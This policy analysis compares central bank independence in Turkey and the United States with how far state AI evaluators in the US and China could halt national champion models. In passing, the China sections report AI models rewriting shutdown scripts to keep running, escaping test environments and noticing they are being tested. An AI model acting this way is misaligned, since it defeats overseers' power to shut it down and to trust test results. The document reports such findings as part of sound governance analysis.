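In the 1980s Turkey's central bank law scored 0.46 on Cukierman and colleagues' index of legal independence, almost the same as the American score of 0.48. But Turkey replaced its governor every two and a half years on average and had inflation of 41% by their measure, while the United States changed its chair once in the decade and had 5%.

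Turkey strengthened its central bank's legal independence after a financial crisis in 2001. By the 2010s the bank scored about 0.9 on a comparable index of legal independence, higher than roughly nine in ten central banks, yet Binder found reports of political pressure on it in 60% of quarters. It was among the central banks that gave in to pressure most often.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believes, against the view of almost all economists, that high interest rates cause inflation. In July 2018 he took over the appointment of Turkey's central bank governor by decree. He dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 for not cutting rates as he wished, and Murat Uysal in November 2020 after the lira fell sharply. In March 2021 he dismissed Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19%. The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut it to 14% by the end of the year. Official inflation exceeded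 85% in October 2022.

Energy prices and the aftermath of the pandemic raised inflation almost everywhere, but in most rich countries it peaked at around 10%. The dismissals and the rate cuts that followed them probably explain much of the difference.

Investors sold the lira heavily, but Erdoğan kept interfering with the central bank for almost two years. He appointed more orthodox officials only after winning re-election in May 2023, and they raised the main rate from 8.5% to 50% by March 2024. Markets can react to interference in ways that hurt the economy, but a determined leader may accept the damage.

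### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

President Trump spent 2025 demanding lower interest rates and threatening to dismiss the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell. In August he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors, the first such attempt in the Fed's 111-year history, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

Early in 2026 the Justice Department sought to investigate Powell over brief testimony he had given to Congress about renovating the Fed's buildings. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that a judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that reviews Fed nominees, had said he would oppose any new nominee until the matter was resolved. Trump therefore had to consider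 that pursuing Powell might delay replacing him.

Powell's term as Fed chair ended in May, and Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, succeeded him. At Warsh's first rate decision, in June, the Fed voted 12–0 against the cut Trump had demanded, as Kuttner reports in *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady* (2026). It kept rates at 3.5% to 3.75%. Levin reports in *Warsh just passed his first independence test at the Fed* (2026) that consumer prices had risen 4.2% in a year and that Trump had called for rates of "1% and maybe lower".

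On 16 September the Fed went further and raised rates by a quarter of a point, the first rise in three years. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* reports that the Dow Jones index fell 1.2% that day, after Warsh suggested more increases might follow. Shares rallied the next day, and *Trump backs Fed’s Warsh following rate hike* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the president supported Warsh. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Goddard's *How Warsh Raised Rates Without Drawing Trump’s Ire* (2026), concluded that Warsh had "for now" reset his relationship with Trump.

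With inflation above 4%, almost any chair would have struggled to justify a cut, so the two decisions are a fairly easy test of Warsh's independence. Trump's mild response is more surprising. He may accept unwelcome news more easily from someone he chose. If so, a president might react less harshly to a finding against the national champion if the AI evaluator's head were someone he trusted rather than a legally protected outsider. But a president could also use the appointment to avoid such findings altogether.

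Trump is still trying to remove Cook, who retains her seat and her vote. In August the White House told her that he was considering it, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October he created a committee of inquiry, which PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) describes as his latest attempt to fire her. Her lawyer objected that one member, Kevin Hassett, had prejudged the case, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). The White House has moved the hearing from 5 November to 14 December. Cook has declined to attend, calling the outcome predetermined, as ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports.

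### What protected the Federal Reserve

American courts made the most visible difference by keeping Cook in office and stopping the subpoenas against Powell. Turkey's law looked stronger, but nobody there stopped the president from dismissing central bank governors. The American judges also considered the economy. Justice Kavanaugh warned in *Trump v. Cook* that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause "turmoil in the U.S. and world economies", as Paul Weiss notes. A lawyer defending the head of an AI institute could not point to a danger that judges would recognise so readily.

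Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms. They share the vote on interest rates with presidents of the regional reserve banks, whom the US president does not appoint, so replacing the chair changes only one vote in twelve. CAISI has a single head. A panel with staggered terms could sign threshold findings instead, but the terms would mean little unless its members were also protected from dismissal.

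The Fed pays its costs from the interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress cannot cut its funding through the annual budget. That financial independence did not protect Powell from the Justice Department, which used the Fed's spending on its buildings as grounds to investigate him. CAISI depends on money that Congress and the Commerce Department control. A levy on AI developers could replace some of that money, but might make CAISI dependent on the companies it evaluates.

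Cukierman and colleagues argue that a central bank governor who outlasts several governments while prices stay stable can build a reputation that makes politicians wary of a fight. The public can compare decades of Fed decisions with the inflation that followed. CAISI is a few years old and has no comparable public record, and even a long record would not show the harms an AI evaluator had prevented.

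Inflation reduces the value of a bond's fixed future payments, so investors who think a president is about to take over the central bank have a reason to sell long-term bonds immediately. Those sales raise the government's borrowing costs. In April 2025, after Trump called Powell "a major loser", American shares, long-term government bonds and the dollar all fell. New tariffs were also unsettling investors, so the attack on Powell explains only part of that fall. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. Markets moved the same way that July on reports that Trump was about to fire him, and recovered after Trump denied it.

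Markets do not always react so strongly. They were fairly calm about the attempt to fire Cook in August 2025, perhaps because investors expected the courts to stop it. Investors can also act on a belief that the pressure will work. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) cites research by Bianchi and colleagues showing that Trump's earlier attacks on the Fed led traders to expect lower rates.

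If a ministry suppressed a finding about an AI model, markets would not react, because investors would not know about it. If investors did learn of a finding, their reaction might well encourage suppression. An honest report that halted a national champion would lower the company's share price the same day, and the president could blame the evaluator for the fall.

### Who would defend an AI evaluator

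The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the financial industry does more than the law to keep inflation low. Banks and investors who lose from inflation lobby for an independent central bank and then for tight policy. If he is right, countries with strong central bank laws have low inflation partly because the same powerful groups wanted both. The same law would achieve much less in a country without such groups, which fits the weak results for developing countries.

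It is also unclear why politicians would keep an arrangement that frustrates them. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) ask why politicians who care about re-election rather than social welfare would create an independent central bank, and note that recent events in Turkey and the United States suggest this independence may be more fragile than people assumed. Even a selfish politician has a reason not to interfere if an organised group will punish interference.

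The people an AI evaluator protects are much harder to organise, because most of them will never know they were at risk. Cybersecurity firms and insurers understand the danger better and could lose money from it. Rival developers would gain if the government halted the champion, but may keep quiet for fear that the next finding will be about them. Allied governments have reason to care too, although in June 2026 they pressed Washington to put Anthropic's models back online.

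That episode also suggests that outside defenders would protect a company from a trumped-up finding better than the public from a suppressed one, because customers notice when they lose a product but not when a ministry hides a warning. Research on central banks is little help in understanding pressure on evaluators to find fault, because politicians almost never push a central bank to be stricter than it wants to be.

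## Whether a Chinese state evaluator could halt a favoured Chinese developer

American courts kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board against the president's wishes. A Chinese evaluator could not expect similar protection from the courts, because the Communist Party leads them as well as the government. This concentration of power also lets the state stop a large company within days, as it has done more than once. It is harder to say whether an evaluator's finding could bring about a halt that the Party's leaders did not want.

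### Ant Group's cancelled share sale

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay and had become a huge consumer lender by 2020. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November of that year. The $35 billion offering would have been the world's largest (Chen and Frost, 2020, *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group*). At its expected value of roughly $310 billion, Ant would have been worth more than any of China's four main state-owned banks (McGregor, 2020, *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech*).

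On 24 October Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. On 2 November the central bank and other regulators summoned him and two Ant executives to a meeting, and the next evening the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* cited the meeting and "a change in the regulatory environment" for financial technology. Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing. When the company and its underwriters called off the Shanghai share sale on 5 November, the exchange described this as their own decision, which it "respects and supports" (*Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd*, 2021).

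The regulators had good reason to worry. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only around 2% of them on its own books, so banks and investors would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. But Ant had published these figures in its prospectus that summer, and the securities regulator still cleared the listing in October. Fortune (2020) suggested that the timing was a reminder to Ma of who was in charge. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

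The leaders may have used a real financial concern to punish Ma, or regulators who had long wanted to act may finally have got permission. Either way, evidence of the danger had been available for months before anyone stopped the sale.

### The review of Didi and the end of the crackdown

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, moved just as quickly against Didi, the country's dominant ride-hailing company. Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, although the CAC had reportedly suggested that it wait. The CAC announced a cybersecurity review on 2 July, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

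The CAC took another year to publish its decision. In July 2022 it fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for illegally collecting customer data and endangering national security. It also fined the chairman and the president 1 million yuan each, according to the official statement in DigiChina's *Translation*. Mayer Brown's *The CAC is Coming* (2022) calls the company's fine the largest ever for a breach of data protection rules. Dissent's *China fines Didi $1.2bn over ‘egregious’ data security violations* (2022) quotes an Al Jazeera report that the investigation had by then driven down Didi's share price and forced the company off the American stock market.

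Pekingnology's *Cyberspace regulator's Q&A on DiDi's $1.2b fine* lists the laws behind the penalty. Two of them, on data security and personal information, took effect after the review had begun, though the CAC held that Didi had kept breaking them. Didi said it sincerely accepted the decision and thanked the authorities for their guidance. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly disputed the American government's evidence in June 2026, and one of its customers sued.

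China's leaders eased the crackdown on technology companies when the economy weakened. Lockdowns and a property slump slowed growth in 2022, and nearly one in five young people in the cities had no job that summer. In April, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, promised to support internet companies. *Didi Fined Over $1 Billion for Violating Cybersecurity Law* (Sun, 2022) described the fine as a possible sign that Didi could return to normal, and the company's app returned to app stores in January 2023. Ant's case ended in July 2023 with a fine of about $1 billion.

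The Chinese state can therefore halt a leading company and accept heavy losses for a year or two. Ant and Didi are weaker evidence that it would halt an AI developer, because China did not need either of them to keep up with the United States in a strategic technology. The leaders also relented when growth suffered, and they could end a halt on an AI developer for the same reason while its model was still dangerous.

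### What China would lose by halting an AI company

In February 2025 Xi invited Jack Ma to a meeting with private entrepreneurs. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, also attended. A month earlier DeepSeek had released a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and many Chinese people saw it as proof that US restrictions on chip sales had failed.

The financial stakes in DeepSeek have since grown much larger. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at about $74 billion in September and that it was preparing to list in Shanghai, on the market that turned Ant away. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that it was raising at least $12 billion in October, with backing from the internet company Tencent.

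The central government supports the AI industry with investment funds and wants AI used throughout the economy. Cities compete for AI companies by offering cheap computing power and investment. Local officials' careers depend partly on economic growth, so the government of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, would have its own reasons to oppose a halt.

Beijing still burdens these companies when it sees a security threat. In July 2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In September the CAC was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading developer, over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). In October the government proposed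 export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*).

Most of this concerns technology or data leaving China. The proposed export controls come closest to a rule about dangerous AI, because they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the draft justifies this ban by the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. But an export ban would not stop a company from building such a system or using it in China.

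### Who tests Chinese models

A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public generally has to register it with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion. The service must first pass a safety assessment, most of which concerns the content of the model's output. TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, set out the details in 2024 and later turned them into a national standard.

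The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. Others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. None of the 31 concerns a model's ability to break into a power grid on its own or help someone make a pathogen.

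The industry ministry is now building its own benchmark. In July 2026, one of its research centres asked companies to help, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark's six headings include content safety, value alignment and privacy. Like the CAC's list, it covers 31 risks in five categories, so it probably builds on that list.

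These are the main bodies that set safety rules for Chinese models or test them:

| Body | What it does | Whom it answers to | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public AI services and can investigate companies | The central government and a Party commission that Xi chairs | Lists of registered services, without test scores |
| TC260 | Writes standards and an annual safety framework | The national standards agency, with guidance from the CAC | Its standards and frameworks |
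| Industry ministry's research centre | Is building a benchmark with companies | The industry ministry | The plan for the benchmark |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests for frontier dangers such as hacking and loss of control | A state-backed laboratory | Research reports, with results |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Represents China abroad and promotes safety research | Unclear; Tsinghua University is its base | Research and policy work |
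| Concordia AI | Tests models for frontier dangers | Nobody in government; developers may commission it | Reports on named models |

From abroad, CnAISDA most resembles the British and American institutes, but it has a different job. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that it is a network of existing organisations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two government-affiliated think tanks. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that it did not seem equipped to test frontier models independently. In 2026 CnAISDA planned more research on how to evaluate these models, according to Tsinghua University. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that it may lose its diplomatic role to a new world AI organisation that China is promoting.

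CAC registration may be a better starting point for a halt, because a service that needs approval stays off the market until the CAC grants it. If the CAC added a test for dangerous capabilities, it could block a model by withholding registration. But the rules exempt research and internal use, so a company could train a dangerous model and run it on its own computers without registering it.

### Danger thresholds in China

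Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, at least on paper. TC260 first described that risk in 2024, and Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that models may hide their abilities from testers or deceive them. It also describes models that altered shutdown scripts to keep running, and others that broke out of test environments into real systems, though it does not identify the developers. But it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". It proposes to grade risks by a system's capability, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it.

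The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Under joint guidelines from May 2026, developers should improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents. In November officials announced plans for laws and safety standards covering AI from development to use, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no text or start date. China therefore has no known binding rule requiring a developer to stop at a given level of dangerous capability.

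The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a private safety organisation, have jointly defined voluntary "red lines" for severe risks. In July 2025 the laboratory publicly reported that none of the leading models it had tested had crossed one, though several had reached lower warning levels. This result provides little evidence about whether the laboratory could have published a finding that a model had crossed a red line.

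On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek adopted its own policy, which refers to the same red lines. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy sorts models into three levels in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek can release them in the normal way.
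- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must test them without their outer safeguards, reduce the risks and get approval from an internal ethics committee before letting people download them.
- L3 models equal or exceed the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release their weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines.

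Neither DeepSeek's policy nor Moonshot's gives a state evaluator a vote. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, and the staff who test models work separately from those who release them. But the company still judges its own models, relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Moonshot voluntarily removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model so that its release would not extend the frontier of hacking ability.

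### What Chinese evaluators can publish

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine companies have released since 2021. The companies published model-specific safety results for only 31 of these models, and for only nine by launch. They may have done other tests privately.

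Concordia AI has shown that a Chinese organisation can publish unwelcome results about a famous Chinese company. In November 2026 its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* reported that the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases when it ran without safeguards, and in 12% with them. Determined attempts to bypass its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek paid for the work but could not change or veto the results. Concordia AI warned that the model often seemed to notice it was being tested, so the shutdown figures should be interpreted cautiously.

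The findings on dangerous capabilities were easier for DeepSeek to accept. Concordia AI found DeepSeek's model less capable than the leading open and closed models in all five areas it tested, so its report gave the government little reason to single the company out for a halt. Concordia AI did warn that a less capable model can still be risky to release if its safeguards are easy to bypass. It may also find it easier to publish because it is outside the government, so readers don't take its view for the Party's. If a state institute said DeepSeek had crossed a red line, the government would have to either halt a national champion or explain why it had not.

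China's early response to COVID-19 gives some idea of how the state might treat such a finding. On 11 January 2020 a team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the first genome of the new coronavirus. The South China Morning Post reported that the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. On 23 January the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. The government could act on a huge scale once its leaders decided to, but the scientists who had helped reveal the danger did not control the timing and may have been punished for publishing.

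### Whether central power makes a halt easier

One argument that China could halt a developer more easily than the United States is the speed with which it acted against Ant and Didi. A Chinese leader who believed a model was dangerous would not have to worry about an election, a hostile legislature or a successful lawsuit. An evaluator could also warn the leadership in private. A private false alarm would embarrass fewer people than a public one, so the evaluator might speak up on weaker evidence than an American agency would.

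This argument fails if the leaders don't want to know. An adviser who threatens a policy that Xi supports has no protection from dismissal and no free press or legislative opposition to turn to. The American government took only an afternoon to halt Anthropic's models in June 2026, so China's advantage in speed is smaller than it looks. Its main advantage is probably that it can keep a halt in place against the company's wishes, as long as the leaders don't change their minds.

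The opposing view is that outsiders could not trust a Chinese evaluator's silence, because it could not publish a finding that contradicted the Party's line. This restriction can leave outsiders knowing almost nothing from silence, even if the evaluator does excellent work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. Its silence lowers that chance to about 1% if it can publish nine out of ten crossings, but only to about 9% if it can publish one in ten.

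These two views are compatible, because China could have the power to halt a dangerous model and still be unable to convince outsiders that it would do so. A secret halt would be especially hard to recognise. Foreign governments might notice a delayed release or an idle data centre, but a shortage of chips could explain either.

A few kinds of evidence would help:

- A halt imposed on a company in good standing because of what its model could do. Ant does not qualify, since the halt came after its founder had offended the regulators, and a finding against a company already in trouble could be a pretext.
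- A dated finding by a state evaluator, published before the leaders had said anything on the subject. If the finding always came after a political signal, the evaluator would probably be justifying a decision made elsewhere.
- The later careers of the people who signed an unwelcome finding, and whether their institute went on publishing.
- A comparison of Chinese and foreign tests on the same models.

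Researchers could start on the last of these now, because anyone can download many of China's best models. British and American government testers have already assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In August an American company, Frontier Security, reported that the same model had escaped from a British test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). If Chinese state evaluators published similar faults about as often as foreign ones, their silence about other models would be stronger evidence that those models lacked such faults. If they regularly failed to report faults that others found, the cause could be censorship or weaker testing.

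This check works only for models whose weights companies release. DeepSeek's new policy would keep the weights of its most dangerous models private. That is sensible if the models really are dangerous, but it would prevent foreign testers from fully examining the models for which they would most need to know whether a Chinese evaluator was telling the truth.

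## Whether a threshold finding should ignore rival nations' progress

American officials cannot be sure that China would halt a dangerous model of its own, so they may see halting one at home as giving up the lead. A state evaluator could disregard rivals' progress and judge only whether the model has crossed the pause threshold. Or it could also consider whether a halt would let a rival take the lead, and let that affect its finding.

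The choice concerns only the finding, so someone can want it to ignore rivals' progress and still think the government should sometimes let a dangerous model run because of what a rival is doing.

### Separating the danger from the decision

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council published a report, now known as the Red Book, on how federal agencies judge the dangers of chemicals. The committee distinguished risk assessment, which describes how a substance might harm people, from risk management, which weighs that harm against everything else to decide what to do. In the closing chapter, *Recommendations*, it urged agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two. It warned that if economics or politics even appears to influence the science, people stop trusting the assessment and may stop accepting the decision too.

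The committee wanted agencies to write a detailed assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and to make it public and have independent scientists review it. It wanted the same for important decisions not to regulate. The second requirement would matter a lot for an AI evaluator, since saying nothing about a national champion is the easiest way to give in to pressure.

The Red Book gives less support to cutting an institute off from ministers. Its committee opposed moving risk assessment into a completely separate organisation, as a House of Representatives bill proposed. It compared several agencies and found no clear evidence that separating the staff reduced the influence of policy on the science. Separation could also keep decision-makers from learning how uncertain the evidence was.

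American air pollution law applies a stricter version of the same idea. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued, arguing that the agency should have considered the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001) that it could not. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Justice Scalia wrote that Congress would have mentioned cost if it had wanted it considered, because cost is "so full of potential for canceling the conclusions drawn from direct health effects".

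The companies argued reasonably that a ruinous limit could itself damage health by closing industries and impoverishing workers. Scalia called this "unquestionably true" but pointed out that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the law. The 1970 version let the EPA waive a deadline for a plant that lacked the necessary technology and whose operation was essential to public health or welfare. States can consider cost when they decide which polluters must cut emissions. In 1981 Congress passed a law that let the agency give steelmakers up to three more years without having to claim that the air was clean.

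The companies also suspected the EPA of secretly considering costs. Scalia replied that if anyone could prove it, a court should throw out the limit. A law that required evaluators to ignore rival nations' progress would similarly give a court grounds to throw out a finding if an evaluator's emails showed that it had softened the finding because of China's progress.

*Whitman* interprets one statute and does not show that ignoring cost leads to better policy. Resources' *Clean Air* called the belief behind the law an "appealing, and expensive, faith". But *Whitman* was about where to set a limit, whereas a threshold finding is more like measuring whether a city's air exceeds it. The argument for ignoring outside considerations is stronger for a measurement, since the price of cleaner air doesn't change how much ozone the air contains. Congress could instead consider China when it sets the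 pause threshold, preferably before anyone knows which company will cross it first.

### A model of the race

Another argument for ignoring rivals' progress is that knowing how close a rival is may make everyone less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

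A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The team also had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

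s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up stops trying when these are equal, which gives

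s = Δ / e

If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these average chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
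| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Once teams know their own, learning about each other's can raise the risk, as in the middle row, though it can lower it when there is less enmity between them, as in the last row.

These are averages over all possible gaps between the teams. A leader who learns that the runner-up is far behind can take every precaution. The danger comes from learning that a rival is close, which is what an official who wants to keep the national champion running would report.

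Armstrong and colleagues' model is a better argument for a halt that officials cannot easily cancel than for a blind finding. In the model, each team chooses its own safety level, and no government can order a halt. If an evaluator ignored China's progress, the company and the president would still know how close China was. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement. The United States and China could hardly agree on a common pause threshold while knowing nothing about each other's models.

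### The case against ignoring rivals

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unconditionally because a halt that leaves the world no safer is pointless. It adds in its current policy that careful developers who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Justice Breyer made a legal version of this argument in his separate opinion in *Whitman*. He thought the EPA could ask whether a rule "promotes safety overall", because a rule that harms health more than it helps does not protect the public. For example, ozone may help prevent skin cancer, so reducing it could also harm health. If a halt let a Chinese company release a more dangerous model first, that would harm safety and not just the economy, so by Breyer's reasoning an evaluator might have to count that harm.

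Whoever orders a halt has good reason to consider the rival first, but the evaluator is poorly placed to do it. It would need to forecast how quickly a Chinese company will progress, how good that company's safeguards will be and how long the American company will need to fix its model. Experience of breaking into hardened browsers is little help in making those forecasts. The forecasts also wouldn't change the fact that the model can do what the testers saw it do.

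People may also doubt that evaluators can ignore what they know about rivals. CAISI's staff assess Chinese models, so they would know roughly how close the nearest rival was while wording the finding. The institute can limit the influence of this knowledge by fixing the tests and definitions in advance, and by having the testers sign and date their finding before they see any new estimate of the rival. These steps would make a change of wording easier to spot, though the testers would still have their earlier knowledge of the rival.

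Politicians would probably sometimes override a finding that ignores the consequences. But if a president lets a model run despite a finding, the public still learns that the model is dangerous, which it wouldn't if the evaluator anticipated his wishes and reported that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Constant overrides could be more harmful, because politicians may stop paying for an institute whose findings only embarrass them.

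### What AI companies promise to do about rivals

Leading developers have already had to decide how much weight to give their rivals' conduct. Under a clause added to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

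In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, though it has since begun revising its rules. The clause is narrower than the usual argument about China because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. A prediction that a rival will release one in three months would not be enough.

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 requires more explanation. The company may decide that the risk from the whole industry is high but still go ahead, partly because its own models add little to it. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge "significant risks in absolute terms" even if its own contribution is small. Readers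 should be able to learn both that a model is dangerous and why the company continued, unless Anthropic redacts the relevant passage.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A new estimate of a competitor's progress could therefore end a delay even if the dangerous model had not changed. The company can also delay for longer than its policy requires. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could extend the six-week delay if he is dissatisfied with progress by January.

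Under DeepSeek's new policy, a model's danger level depends on how it compares with competitors' models. If an American company released a better model, DeepSeek's could drop to a lower level without becoming any less dangerous. A pause threshold should not work this way, because a country's leading developer could then escape a finding whenever a foreign company moved ahead.

The rule also needs to state openly whether rivals' progress matters. In 2026, commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were still debating whether Anthropic's original promise to pause had ever applied regardless of what others did.

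### A blind finding and a public waiver

A government could have the evaluator publish a finding that leaves out rivals' progress, and then have a politician designated by law decide whether to halt the model. That politician could waive the halt because of a rival only by publishing the reasons. Naming one person matters because the public still does not know whose judgment decided the order against Anthropic in June 2026.

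The waiver would have to repeat the finding unchanged. It would also have to give:

- an estimate of how far behind the rival is, with a range and the method behind it;
- how long the company would need to make the model safe;
- what the country would do with the lead it kept;
- conditions on the model's use, and a date on which the waiver ends.

A waiver's end date matters because an open-ended waiver for an AI model would amount to abolishing the threshold for the company that makes it. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets the EPA give a polluted area up to ten years to meet a limit, then at most two one-year extensions.

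In the United States, if the finding automatically triggered a halt, the head of the evaluator could lose any protection from dismissal, as *Bowsher v. Synar* suggests. Congress could instead require the named politician to publish either a halt order or a waiver within, say, two weeks. But the politician might be able to ignore the deadline without consequence, since it is unclear who could sue.

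The evaluator would have less to fear from reporting a danger because the politician could lawfully let the model run anyway. Some fear would remain, since the politician would resent having to defend a waiver.

Waivers could also become a favour for well-connected companies. Written reasons would make such unfairness much easier to see than it was in June 2026, when the government published none. If a government halted Anthropic but let OpenAI continue with an equally dangerous model, it would have to explain why the same Chinese rival justified a waiver for only one company.

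Under the race model, publishing the reasons for a waiver might encourage Chinese developers to cut corners, because they would learn that an American model had crossed a danger threshold and roughly how far ahead it was. A range such as "three to nine months" would reveal less than an exact figure. If the evidence came from spying, the politician could publish the range and show the evidence to the intelligence committees in Congress.

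### A rival said to be three months behind

Suppose an evaluator concludes that an American model is just over the threshold, and the company needs six months to make it safe. Officials believe a Chinese developer is three months behind. Because the result is so close, an evaluator that considered China would be especially tempted to soften its wording. Under the two-step design, the evaluator must report that the model crossed the threshold, and the politician weighs China's progress.

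A waiver does not stop the Chinese model, so if the American company continues, the world gets one dangerous model immediately and perhaps another three months later. The waiver makes the world safer only if the United States can use its lead to reduce the danger from the Chinese model, for instance by finding and fixing flaws in critical software before that model can exploit them.

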